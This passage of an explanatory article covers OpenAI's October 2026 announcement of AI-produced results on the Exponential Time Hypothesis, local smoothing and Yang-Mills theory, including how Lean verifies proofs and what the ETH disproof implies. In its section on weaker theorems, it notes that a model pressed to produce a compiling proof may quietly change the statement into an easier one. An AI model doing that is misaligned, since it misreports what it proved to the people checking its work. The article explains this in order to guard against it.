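# OpenAI's October 2026 results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, local smoothing and quantum Yang-Mills theory

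## The announcement of 26 October 2026 and how a computer checks a proof

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced three results that its internal AI models had produced: a disproof in computer science, a proof in mathematics and a set of existence proofs in physics. The announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people had yet to turn into scientific understanding.

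The computer science result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. OpenAI's model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least 2^(δn), where n is the number of variables and δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI published the manuscript with code in Lean, a programming language whose small core program checks every step of a proof.

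In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that a wave can focus at its sharpest only briefly, so that its focusing at a typical moment is far weaker than the worst case. OpenAI's model proved this local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, and with it the Kakeya conjecture (on sets that contain a unit segment in every direction) and Stein's restriction conjecture (on how the Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves, behaves on curved surfaces). OpenAI published both the manuscript and the Lean code for this result too.

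For half a century, physicists had calculated with quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force that binds quarks into protons and neutrons, without a rigorous proof that the theory exists as a mathematical object. OpenAI's models proved that it exists in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). They proved the same for a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics and for pure Yang-Mills theory, the theory of the strong force without quarks. OpenAI published no manuscript or code for the physics on 26 October. It held them back on the advice of outside physicists, and they came out in stages during November.

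### The order of events

The physics result came more than a month before the other two. The dates below come mainly from *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026), a news report on the Chinese site Science Net. A "natural-language proof" is written in ordinary mathematical prose, and a "formalization" is a translation of a theorem and its proof into a language such as Lean.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
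| 9 September | A model produces a natural-language proof that pure Yang-Mills theory exists |
| 18 September | A model produces a natural-language proof that QCD exists |
| 16 October | OpenAI completes the physics formalization; on the same day a model produces a natural-language disproof of ETH |
| 17 October | OpenAI has the ETH disproof in Lean |
| 18 October | A model produces a natural-language proof of local smoothing |
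| 19 October | OpenAI has the local smoothing proof in Lean |
| 25 October | Date on the public ETH manuscript |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces all three results; the ETH and local smoothing files are on GitHub, a site for sharing code, within a day |
| 10 November | The first physics files appear on GitHub |
| 25 November | The outside physicists release all the remaining physics material they hold |

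The September and October dates for the proofs come from OpenAI's own account of when its models finished. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese site DoNews that closely paraphrases the company's post, gives the same dates for ETH and local smoothing. 张 is the only source for the physics dates. The date on the public ETH manuscript, nine days after the disproof itself, comes from *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026).

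OpenAI had asked five physicists to examine the physics. On 3 November the five, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking a Lean proof for pure Yang-Mills theory and hoped to release it the following week. They did, but part of it was still missing, as Lausson (2026) reported for the French site Numerama in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*. The rest followed on 25 November.

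As the table shows, OpenAI formalized the ETH and local smoothing proofs in Lean within about a day each, but the Yang-Mills proof only after 37 days and the QCD proof after 28. The subject probably explains part of the difference, since quantum field theory needs many formal definitions before the theorem can be stated. OpenAI may also have started formalizing the physics proofs late.

### The model, the compute and the prompts

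OpenAI has disclosed little about the system that produced the three results announced on 26 October. On 6 October the company had released several hundred other mathematical results, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to "an internal frontier model", the one behind its earlier result on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. The company said it was working towards a release of that model. It is a fair guess that the same model, or a close relative, produced the 26 October results, because the Yang-Mills proof predates the 6 October release by four weeks and the ETH disproof follows it by ten days. But neither 张 nor 杨 names a model. 杨 does describe both the ETH manuscript and its Lean proof as the model's own output.

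The nearest figures for compute also come from the 6 October release, where OpenAI said the average result took roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the chatbot. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) and a cost of $100 to $1,000 per result. The average is a poor guide to the hardest cases. OpenAI noted that the most striking result in that release, a theorem restricting where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours. ETH, local smoothing and Yang-Mills are problems of comparable weight, so the three-hour average may not apply to them either.

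According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems for the 6 October release and produced results on 372. 张, 杨 and Popular AI give neither a similar count nor a compute figure in their accounts of the later results. So it is hard to judge whether a model would disprove something like ETH on most attempts or did so once in a very large number of tries.

A prompt can contain an idea from a human expert, such as a hint about which method to try, so without seeing the prompt an outsider cannot tell how much of a proof's strategy came from people. OpenAI's 6 October release included prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. None of the three reports on the later results includes a prompt.

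All of this is relevant to what the models can do and at what price, but not to whether the proofs are correct, because anyone can check a proof without knowing how it was found. A computer did most of the checking for these results.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians normally write for other mathematicians, so they skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. A referee judges whether those gaps are easy to fill, which is difficult when a proof is very long. Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* gives the example of Harald Helfgott, who in 2013 announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Others found problems, which Helfgott repaired, and the argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages. A formal proof includes every step, and each is basic enough for a computer to check mechanically.

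A complete piece of Lean can be three lines long:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : IsEven (n + n) :=
  ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The first line is a definition. It introduces the term `IsEven` and fixes its meaning: a natural number n is even if there exists some k with n = 2k. (`Nat` stands for the natural numbers, `Prop` for a statement that can be true or false, and `∃` for "there exists".)

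The second line, up to `:=`, is the formal statement, the exact theorem that the proof will establish. It means that for every natural number n, n + n is even. The statement uses `IsEven`, so its meaning depends on the definition in line one.

The third line is the proof. To show that some k exists, it is enough to give one, and this proof gives n. The equation n + n = 2n still has to be proved. The word `omega` calls an automatic procedure for simple whole-number arithmetic, which builds that proof. If the line had given n + 1 instead, the equation would have been n + n = 2(n + 1), which is false for every n, so the procedure would have failed and Lean would have reported an error.

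Lean's core checker, called the kernel, then goes through the full proof that now lies behind the short third line. It accepts a step only if the step follows from the definitions, the rules of the logic or a theorem it has already accepted. Lean suits AI so well because the kernel checks whatever a model or a procedure like `omega` produces, so neither has to be reliable. Users do have to trust the kernel itself, which is a comparatively small program. A bug in it could in principle let a false proof through, so careful users also run a second kernel written by other programmers. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post about a different mathematical release of 2026, lists an independent kernel among the checks that anyone can repeat on that release.

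Two features of Lean allow a proof to pass while something is still missing, and a checker has to look for both. One is the word `sorry`, a placeholder that an author puts where a proof should go in order to continue with the rest of a long argument. If the third line of the example were just `sorry`, Lean would accept the file and print a warning. A finished formalization must contain no `sorry` in the chain of theorems on which the main result depends.

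The other is the axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Three axioms, on which Lean's standard library rests, are permitted: one about when two statements count as equal, one about grouping equivalent objects together, and the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use without comment. But an author can add more by writing `axiom` in front of any statement, including a false one, and a false axiom can be used to prove anything. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* is a Lean project presented as settling the most famous open question in computer science, with a proof that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. According to its description, the code contains no `sorry` and has two added axioms, which the author describes as classical results with published proofs. The kernel has not checked those two results, so anyone who wants to rely on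 the theorem must first establish that both are true and that the Lean versions express them correctly. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a given theorem, and any use of `sorry` appears in the same list.

### How fast formalization has become

Until recently, formalizing a serious proof took experts months or years, and AI systems were bad at it. In a May 2026 paper, Meta claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but according to Quanta Magazine the work was full of errors. Then in early September Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, used a large group of AI agents to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents took 11 days and wrote about 13 million lines of code. By 9 November Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours. In the same weeks the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that spans tens of thousands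 of pages, and found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. Helfgott's theorem on sums of three primes was formalized on 10 November.

Given that background, a one-day formalization of the ETH disproof or the local smoothing proof is unsurprising. No one will read 13 million lines of Lean, and no one needs to, because the kernel checks them. People can concentrate instead on whether the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one, which the kernel does not check.

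### Valid proofs of weaker theorems

Suppose a company announces that its model has proved Euclid's theorem that there is no largest prime number, and publishes this file as evidence:

```lean
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop := p > 1 ∧ (2 ∣ p → p = 2)
theorem no_largest_prime (n : Nat) : ∃ p, p > n ∧ IsPrime p :=
  ⟨2 * n + 3, by omega, by omega, fun h => by omega⟩
```

The theorem in the second line looks correct. It states that for every number n there is a prime p larger than n. The kernel accepts the proof, and the file contains no `sorry` and no added axiom.

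The problem is in line one, which defines a prime. A prime is a number above 1 that only 1 and the number itself divide, but this definition tests only one divisor: if 2 divides p, then p must be 2. It therefore counts 9, 15 and 21 as primes. For every n, the proof uses 2n + 3, which is always odd and always larger than n. This shows that there is no largest number in the collection made up of 2 and all the odd numbers above 1. That result is true but weaker than Euclid's theorem. Euclid's theorem implies it, because every prime belongs to the collection, but it does not imply Euclid's theorem.

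The check would come out the same if the author had replaced the names `IsPrime` and `no_largest_prime` with `A` and `B`. The fault can also be in the theorem's statement. Even with a correct definition of primes, an author could leave out the condition `p > n`, and then the number 2 would work for every n.

None of this requires cheating. A model that has to produce a proof that compiles may gradually change the statement into one it can prove, and a human author can make the same mistake. The remedy is a statement check, in which people read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, and confirm that together they express the announced result. Popular AI points out that Lean's own guidance on validating proofs separates the question of whether a proof is valid from the question of what its statement means.

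The amount of work this takes varies widely. For the theorem about the zeta function in the 6 October release, the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, the large shared library of Lean mathematics. Many people had already used that definition for other purposes, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. The release that noze describes includes a file that lists twelve main theorems, with the location of each and the axioms it uses, so a checker can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages of mathematics. A tool called Comparator tests whether a submitted proof proves a statement that somebody else wrote beforehand. Most results get less attention. Four days after the 6 October release, which came with Lean proofs for 42% of its problems, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements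 matched the original ones.

The ETH disproof falls somewhere in the middle. Its formal theorem concerns an algorithm that counts the ways of satisfying a formula, so someone checking it needs to confirm that the code defines formulas, machines and running time in the ordinary way, and that a fast way of counting solutions also decides whether one exists (it does, since a formula has a solution exactly when the count is above zero). Popular AI also spotted a small difference between the Lean proof and the manuscript. Leaving aside a factor that is polynomial in the length of the input, the manuscript has a running time of 2 raised to a constant times n(log log n)/√(log n). The Lean theorem has (log log n)² instead of log log n, which means a slightly slower algorithm. In both versions the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, which is enough to contradict ETH. The Lean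 proof therefore establishes that the hypothesis is false, but the faster running time rests on the natural-language proof.

The physics needed by far the most work, because standard libraries have no definition of a quantum Yang-Mills theory to compare against. Douglas and colleagues spent the days around 3 November confirming that the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched those that physicists and mathematicians normally use. In their statement of 25 November, under the same title, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question for a problem like this one is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered them had in fact been slightly too weak, and the proof had to pass stronger tests that the committee devised.

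## What the Exponential Time Hypothesis said and what falls with it

ETH is a conjecture about how fast any computer program can solve 3-SAT. Small cases of 3-SAT are easy to do by hand. Take four variables a, b, c and d, each of them true or false, and this formula:

(a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d)

The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A literal is a variable or its negation, and each pair of brackets contains a clause of three literals. The task is to choose values that make at least one literal true in every clause.

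Suppose a is true and b is false. Then the second clause holds only if c is true and the third only if c is false, so this choice fails. If b is true instead, the first three clauses hold whatever c is, and the fourth holds if c is false. So a = true, b = true, c = false works for either value of d.

There are 2^n combinations of values for n variables (16 for four variables), and the obvious algorithm tries them all. For 3-SAT, a randomized algorithm by Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane is much faster, taking about 1.307^n steps, or 2^(0.386n), in an analysis by Hertli. Hansen, Kaplan, Zamir and Zwick improved on that very slightly in 2019. Decades of work had reduced the coefficient of n in the exponent, and ETH is the conjecture that it cannot be brought arbitrarily close to zero.

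Let k-SAT be the same problem with up to k literals in a clause. Let s_k be the greatest lower bound of the numbers δ for which some algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^(δn), ignoring factors polynomial in the length of the formula. Formally, ETH is the statement that s_3 > 0. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999, building on work with Francis Zane.

Because s_3 is an infimum, it could be zero even if there were one algorithm for δ = 0.1, another for δ = 0.01 and so on, but no single algorithm that beats them all. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, therefore separates the original ETH from "uniform ETH", which rules out only a single algorithm with running time 2^(o(n)), where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than every fixed multiple of n. The original version implies the uniform one. Nobody knows whether the converse holds, because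 having an algorithm for each δ does not provide a way to combine them into one. OpenAI's model refuted both versions by finding a single algorithm with an explicit running time, 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))). Anthropic published an independent disproof within two days.

### Between P ≠ NP and SETH

P ≠ NP is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time. ETH is stronger because it also rules out an algorithm that takes 2^(√n) steps, which P ≠ NP allows. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is stronger still. It is the conjecture that, as clauses get longer, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2^n assignments. Formally, s_k approaches 1 as k grows, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n).

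The evidence for ETH was mostly that people had looked for a faster algorithm and not found one. Bill Gasarch, who writes a blog on complexity theory with Lance Fortnow, gave his reasons in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), which reproduces notes he had written about two years earlier. He could argue for P ≠ NP by pointing out that a fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, but he had no comparable argument for ETH and wished he had. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in hypotheses like SETH, but that computer scientists "will not likely disprove these assumptions in the near future", a prediction that held for ten years.

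### The sparsification lemma

ETH became so useful because hundreds of other problems are tied to 3-SAT. The ties depend on a lemma of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane.

The difficulty it solves arises when we use a 3-SAT algorithm on a 4-SAT formula. We first have to split each clause (p ∨ q ∨ r ∨ t) into (p ∨ q ∨ z) ∧ (¬z ∨ r ∨ t), where z is a new variable. This adds one variable per clause, and a 4-SAT formula on n variables can have around n^4 clauses. A 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2^(0.01N) steps on N variables doesn't help when N is around n^4.

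The sparsification lemma avoids this problem. For every k and every η > 0, it turns a k-SAT formula F on n variables into a list of at most 2^(ηn) formulas, such that F is satisfiable exactly when at least one formula on the list is. Each formula on the list has at most Cn clauses, where C depends on k and η but not on n.

The algorithm looks for large groups of clauses that share literals, such as (x ∨ y ∨ a₁), (x ∨ y ∨ a₂) and so on up to (x ∨ y ∨ a₁₀₀). Either x ∨ y is true, and this one short clause replaces all hundred, or x and y are both false, and then a₁ to a₁₀₀ must all be true. Both cases leave a much simpler formula. The algorithm follows both and repeats until no large group remains. Since it branches only when doing so simplifies the formula a lot, the number of branches stays under 2^(ηn). A smaller η means fewer formulas but more clauses in each.

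If s_3 = 0, we can solve k-SAT in time 2^(εn) for any ε > 0. We sparsify with η = ε/2 and then split the clauses, which leaves each formula on the list with at most Dn variables for some constant D. A 3-SAT algorithm with exponent ε/(2D) solves each formula in 2^(εn/2) steps. There are at most 2^(εn/2) formulas, so the total time is 2^(εn), up to polynomial factors. Hence s_k = 0 for every k, so if ETH is false, SETH is false too.

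The same lemma connects 3-SAT to problems about graphs. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them. A formula with m clauses can be turned into a graph with three vertices for each clause, one per literal. Edges connect the three vertices of each clause to each other, and every literal to each copy of its negation. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the graph has an independent set of m vertices. The graph has 3m vertices, and after sparsification m is at most Cn, so an algorithm that takes 2^(o(N)) steps on N vertices would solve 3-SAT in 2^(o(n)). A vertex cover (a set of vertices that touches every edge) is what remains after removing an independent set, so the same holds for vertex cover. A similar construction works for colouring a graph with three colours so that neighbours differ.

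The translation also works in the other direction. Independent set can be encoded with one variable per vertex, one clause per edge and a small circuit that counts the chosen vertices, using O(N) variables in total. For 3-colouring, three variables per vertex are enough. So if one of these problems has a 2^(o(n)) algorithm, they all do. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives vertex cover, independent set and k-set cover as examples of problems that have such algorithms because ETH is false.

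### An example with 1,000 variables

For n = 1000, trying every assignment takes 2^1000 steps, and the 1.307^n algorithm takes about 2^386. A computer doing 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have done about 2^118. Since s_3 is zero, an algorithm with exponent 0.01 also exists, and it takes some constant times 2^10, or 1,024, steps. But the definition of s_3 puts no limit on that constant, which could be larger than 2^1000.

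The new running time has this problem. With logarithms to base 2 and, generously, a constant of 1 hidden in the O, the exponent n log log n/√(log n) is about 1,050 at n = 1000, which is worse than trying every possibility. It doesn't drop below 0.386n until n is around 2^560, or below 0.01n until n is around 2^(5,000,000).

The actual constants are worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the manuscript's parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The version that attains the stated bound needs at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, and the version in the main text needs at least 2^(10^10) variables. On any formula that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm therefore does only exhaustive search.

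### What is now false

ETH, uniform ETH and SETH are false. The counting version of ETH is also false, because the new algorithm counts solutions. *Uniform Quantum Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness of Arithmetized k-Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) defines a quantum version of SETH, which is false too. That version ruled out quantum algorithms that take 2^((1−ε)n/2) steps for every clause length, but a quantum computer can run the new classical algorithm, which is faster than that.

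Lower bounds are also false for other problems that translate efficiently back into 3-SAT. Independent set, vertex cover and 3-colouring on n vertices do not need 2^(δn) time for any fixed δ > 0. Neither does finding the largest clique (a set of vertices that are all joined to each other), since a clique is an independent set in the graph that has edges exactly where the original has none. For vertex cover, a standard preprocessing step shrinks the graph to at most 2k vertices, where k is the size of the cover sought, so an algorithm with running time 2^(o(k)) times a polynomial now exists.

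Fortnow mentions a more general consequence in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that an ordinary machine can now simulate T steps of a nondeterministic machine, which can guess, in time 2^(O(T(log log T)³/√(log T))). The obvious simulation takes 2^(O(T)).

### Lower bounds that have lost their support

Most results based on ETH, by contrast, have the form "if problem A had a fast algorithm, 3-SAT would have one too". Since 3-SAT does have a fast algorithm, these results no longer rule one out for A. But they don't imply that A has one. Getting a fast algorithm for A from the one for 3-SAT would take a reduction from A to 3-SAT that keeps the formula small enough, and often no such reduction is known.

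**Planar graphs.** A planar graph is one that can be drawn without crossing edges. Vertex cover on a planar graph can be solved in 2^(O(√n)) time, and under ETH this was optimal. The proof draws a 3-SAT formula in the plane and replaces each crossing with a small gadget. If s is the number of variables plus clauses, there can be about s² crossings, so the graph has about s² vertices, and an algorithm with running time 2^(o(√n)) would solve 3-SAT in 2^(o(s)). This would have contradicted ETH, but ETH is now refuted, so the proof no longer rules out such an algorithm. The new SAT algorithm does not directly provide one, because its saving is so small that its 2^(o(n)) running time is far slower than 2^(O(√n)).

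The treewidth t of a graph measures how far it is from being a tree. Many algorithms work through a tree-like decomposition of the graph, keeping a table of partial solutions for about t vertices at a time. For independent set, this takes 2^(O(t)) time. ETH ruled out 2^(o(t))-time algorithms for independent set and 2^(o(t log t))-time algorithms for finding the smallest number of colours needed to colour a graph.

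Molter recovers both bounds, with a technical condition, from FPT ≠ W[1], the assumption that no algorithm finds a clique of k vertices in time F(k)·n^c, where F is any computable function and c is a constant independent of k. The idea is to encode a clique problem on n vertices as a graph whose treewidth t is at most g(k)·log n, for some function g. If a solver took 2^(o(t)) time, its exponent would be at most t/g(k) once t is large enough. That is at most log n, so the 2^(o(t)) factor would be at most n. The smaller cases depend only on k, so cliques could be found within the time that the assumption rules out. The technical condition is that one can compute how large t must be for this bound on the exponent to hold. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so Molter's assumption is weaker and safer.

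**k-clique.** Under ETH, no algorithm could find a clique of k vertices in time f(k)·n^(o(k)). One proof starts from 3-colouring a graph on N vertices. Divide the vertices into k groups, and make each of the at most 3^(N/k) colourings of each group a vertex of a new graph. Connect two colourings from different groups if they are compatible. A clique of size k then gives a colouring of the original graph, and an n^(o(k)) algorithm would find it in 2^(o(N)) time.

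Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, points out that this reduction goes only one way and that the new SAT algorithms are not known to give such a clique algorithm. A direct translation of k-clique into SAT needs log n bits to name each chosen vertex, so a missing edge becomes a clause of about 2 log n literals, but the new algorithm works only for clauses of fixed length. A long-standing method for k-clique uses fast matrix multiplication and takes about n^(ωk/3) time, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, now known to be at most 9/4. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, mention a faster algorithm from 2026, but its exponent still grows in proportion to k.

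**Orthogonal vectors and edit distance.** The bounds for these two problems came from SETH. The orthogonal vectors problem starts with two lists, each containing q vectors of 0s and 1s. The task is to decide whether a vector from one list and a vector from the other have no 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about q² steps.

The formula at the start of this section shows the connection. Its variables split into the halves (a, b) and (c, d). Each assignment to a half gets a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the assignment makes that clause true and 1 if not. The vector for a = b = true is (0, 0, 0, 1), and the vector for c = false, d = true is (1, 1, 0, 0). These vectors have no 1 in common, so the two assignments together satisfy the formula. The vector for c = d = true is (0, 0, 1, 1), which shares a 1 with (0, 0, 0, 1) in the last position, so combining c =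 d = true with a = b = true makes the fourth clause false.

With n variables, each list has q vectors, where q is about 2^(n/2), so an algorithm that took q^1.9 steps would solve SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another, and the textbook method for computing it takes quadratic time. Backurs and Indyk proved that a substantially faster method would contradict SETH. A later reduction by Bringmann and Künnemann turns two lists of q vectors, each with d entries, into two binary strings whose length is proportional to qd.

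With SETH refuted, a running time of 2^(0.95n) for k-SAT is no longer surprising. The quadratic lower bounds still have some support, though. Cygan and co-workers hypothesized that SAT with clauses of any length cannot be solved in time 2^((1−ε)n) times a polynomial in the number of clauses, and Brunner and colleagues note that this hypothesis is still open. Splitting the variables works for clauses of any length, so the hypothesis also implies quadratic lower bounds for orthogonal vectors (when the vectors have enough entries) and for edit distance.

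Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, derives the same bounds from another hypothesis, about a special family of formulas whose clauses have about log n literals. That hypothesis is recent and narrow, so it is hard to be confident in it. Chukhin's result needs no hypothesis, but it applies only to circuits with a fixed number of layers. He proved that such circuits cannot do much better than exhaustive search on orthogonal vectors if the number of entries per vector is a large enough power of log n.

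### Repairing the bounds

Most of the old lower bounds survive with a slightly smaller exponent, so Brunner and colleagues disagree with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant". They use the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, nine years before ETH. SH is the conjecture that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)). Brunner and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with n variables in place of L. The new algorithm saves only about a factor of √(log n) in the exponent, which is less than any fixed power of n, so it does not contradict SH.

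The old reductions can then be reused. The table's middle columns come from Brunner and colleagues, and the bounds under SH hold for every ε > 0.

| Problem | Running time ruled out by ETH | Running time ruled out by SH | The ETH bound today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover, independent set, 3-colouring on n vertices | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) | False |
| A tour through every vertex of a planar graph | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) | Open |
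| Shortest tour of n points in the plane | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) | Open |
| Smallest number of colours, treewidth t | 2^(o(t log t)) | 2^(t^(1−ε)) | Open |
| k×k clique | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) | Open |

The last two rows of the table show that SH cannot separate an exponent of k from one of k log k, which ETH could. In k×k clique, the vertices form k rows of k, and the clique must take one from each row. Szeider has proposed taking the old k log k bound for this problem as a hypothesis in its own right. Molter reports that this would also restore the old bound on finding k-cliques.

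It is unclear how far to trust SH, because the main evidence for it is that nobody has found an algorithm that refutes it. The evidence for ETH used to be the same. According to Gasarch, Anthropic refuted two other conjectures that autumn. It found an n^1.9992 algorithm for 3SUM (do three of n given numbers add up to zero?) and an n^2.9995 algorithm for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. People had conjectured that the exponents 2 and 3 were the best possible.

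In *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, Fischer (2026) then refuted a fourth hypothesis, about cliques in hypergraphs (graphs whose edges join three or more vertices). He describes the result as almost entirely due to AI. None of these refutations follows from the failure of ETH, but they make it harder to be confident in any hypothesis of this kind. Brunner and colleagues list weaker hypotheses to fall back on if SH fails.

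### What the algorithm does not reach

P versus NP is exactly as open as before. The new running time grows faster than every polynomial, and faster than 2^(n^0.99).

The algorithm also does not speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow's examples are Subset Sum (do some of n given numbers add up to a target?) and the travelling salesman problem, whose best known algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n steps. Translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables for the new algorithm to help. He writes that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^(o(1))) time, and the new algorithm is far slower than that.

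Surprisingly few extra variables are enough to cancel the saving. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* discusses problems in which the chosen vertices must form a connected piece of the graph. A natural way to express this in a formula is to give each vertex a pointer to a parent in a tree. Each pointer takes about log n bits, so the formula has about n log n variables. With that many variables, the exponent in the new running time becomes roughly n·√(log n)·log log n, which is worse than n.

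### Circuit lower bounds

A faster SAT algorithm can also be used to prove that certain functions are hard to compute with circuits, which are networks of logic gates that each combine two bits. Ryan Williams discovered this connection, and Jahanjou, Miles and Viola later tightened it. According to Chukhin, nobody has proved that any function in NP needs more than a linear number of gates.

Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, set out the argument in the form that applies now. It concerns E^NP, the class of problems that a machine can solve in time 2^(O(m)) on m-bit inputs if it can also get immediate answers to questions in NP. It goes like this:

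1. There is a problem that a guessing machine can solve in 2^n steps but not in 2^(n/2).
2. The reduction of Jahanjou, Miles and Viola turns the machine's run into a gigantic 3-SAT formula. The formula is so regular that a circuit of O(n) gates can produce clause number i from the number i.
3. If the formula is satisfiable, it has a first satisfying assignment. This is far too long to write out quickly, but computing any one bit of it is a problem in E^NP.
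4. Suppose every problem in E^NP had small circuits. A machine could then guess a small circuit for the assignment.
5. To check the guess, the machine combines three copies of that circuit with the clause circuit. The result outputs 1 exactly when clause i fails, so the machine has to confirm that no i gives 1. That is itself a satisfiability problem.

Trying every i takes about 2^n steps, which step 1 allows. But if the guessed circuit has s gates, the question in step 5 can be written as a 3-SAT formula with about 3s variables and few clauses. The new method solves such formulas in 2^(O(s/√(log s))) steps. If s were below a small multiple of n√(log n), the whole check would finish in under 2^(n/2) steps, which step 1 rules out.

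Some problem in E^NP needs on the order of m√(log m) gates for infinitely many input lengths m. This is a corollary in OpenAI's manuscript, and Wu and Wang extend it, with a slightly weaker bound, to circuits whose AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. The gain is modest because √(log m) grows extremely slowly and E^NP is a much larger class than NP. A faster SAT algorithm would raise the bound.

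### Cryptography and practical solvers

The disproof does not break encryption, as Popular AI noted the day after the announcement. No cipher leads to a formula with 2^131071 variables, which is Szeider's threshold, so the new method is no practical threat. Even without the enormous constants, it would be a poor attack. Recovering an n-bit key by SAT needs a variable for roughly every gate in the cipher's circuit, so the attack beats trying all 2^n keys only if the circuit has fewer than about √(log n) gates per key bit, which is about 3 for such sizes. AES, the standard cipher, uses more than a hundred gates per key bit.

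Cryptographers have also known about subexponential attacks on RSA for decades and have responded by using longer keys. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

The theory of cryptography is more affected. Some proposed schemes use functions in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. Inverting such a function on n bits is a SAT problem with n variables and clauses of fixed length, so it can now be done in 2^(o(n)) time. A security proof that assumed inversion takes 2^(δn) time needs a weaker assumption.

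Practical SAT solvers, which companies use to check chip designs and software, gain nothing from the new algorithm. They do well because they exploit the structure of industrial formulas, and they were already far faster on those formulas than any worst-case bound would suggest. The disproof of ETH removes one theoretical reason to think a much better worst-case algorithm was impossible, but a useful one would have to start saving time on formulas with thousands of variables.

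## How the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved

OpenAI's model disproved ETH with an algorithm that counts solutions. For every fixed clause length k, the algorithm takes a k-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses and computes exactly how many assignments satisfy it, in time

(n + m)^(O(1)) · 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n)))

and with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the formula. The constants hidden in the O's depend on k. If the formula has at most Dn clauses for some fixed D, the second factor improves to 2^(O(n/√(log n))), with constants that also depend on D.

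For each k, a single deterministic algorithm achieves this bound. The proof explicitly describes each step and fixes the parameters, but it does not give the constants in the running time.

The manuscript is about sixty pages long and contains two algorithms. The main text presents an algorithm based on interpolation (reconstructing a polynomial from its values at a few points). It is slightly slower than the algorithm in an appendix, which works on a network of small tables and gives the bound above. The account below mostly follows *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026), which explains the interpolation algorithm step by step.

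### Why splitting a formula is hard

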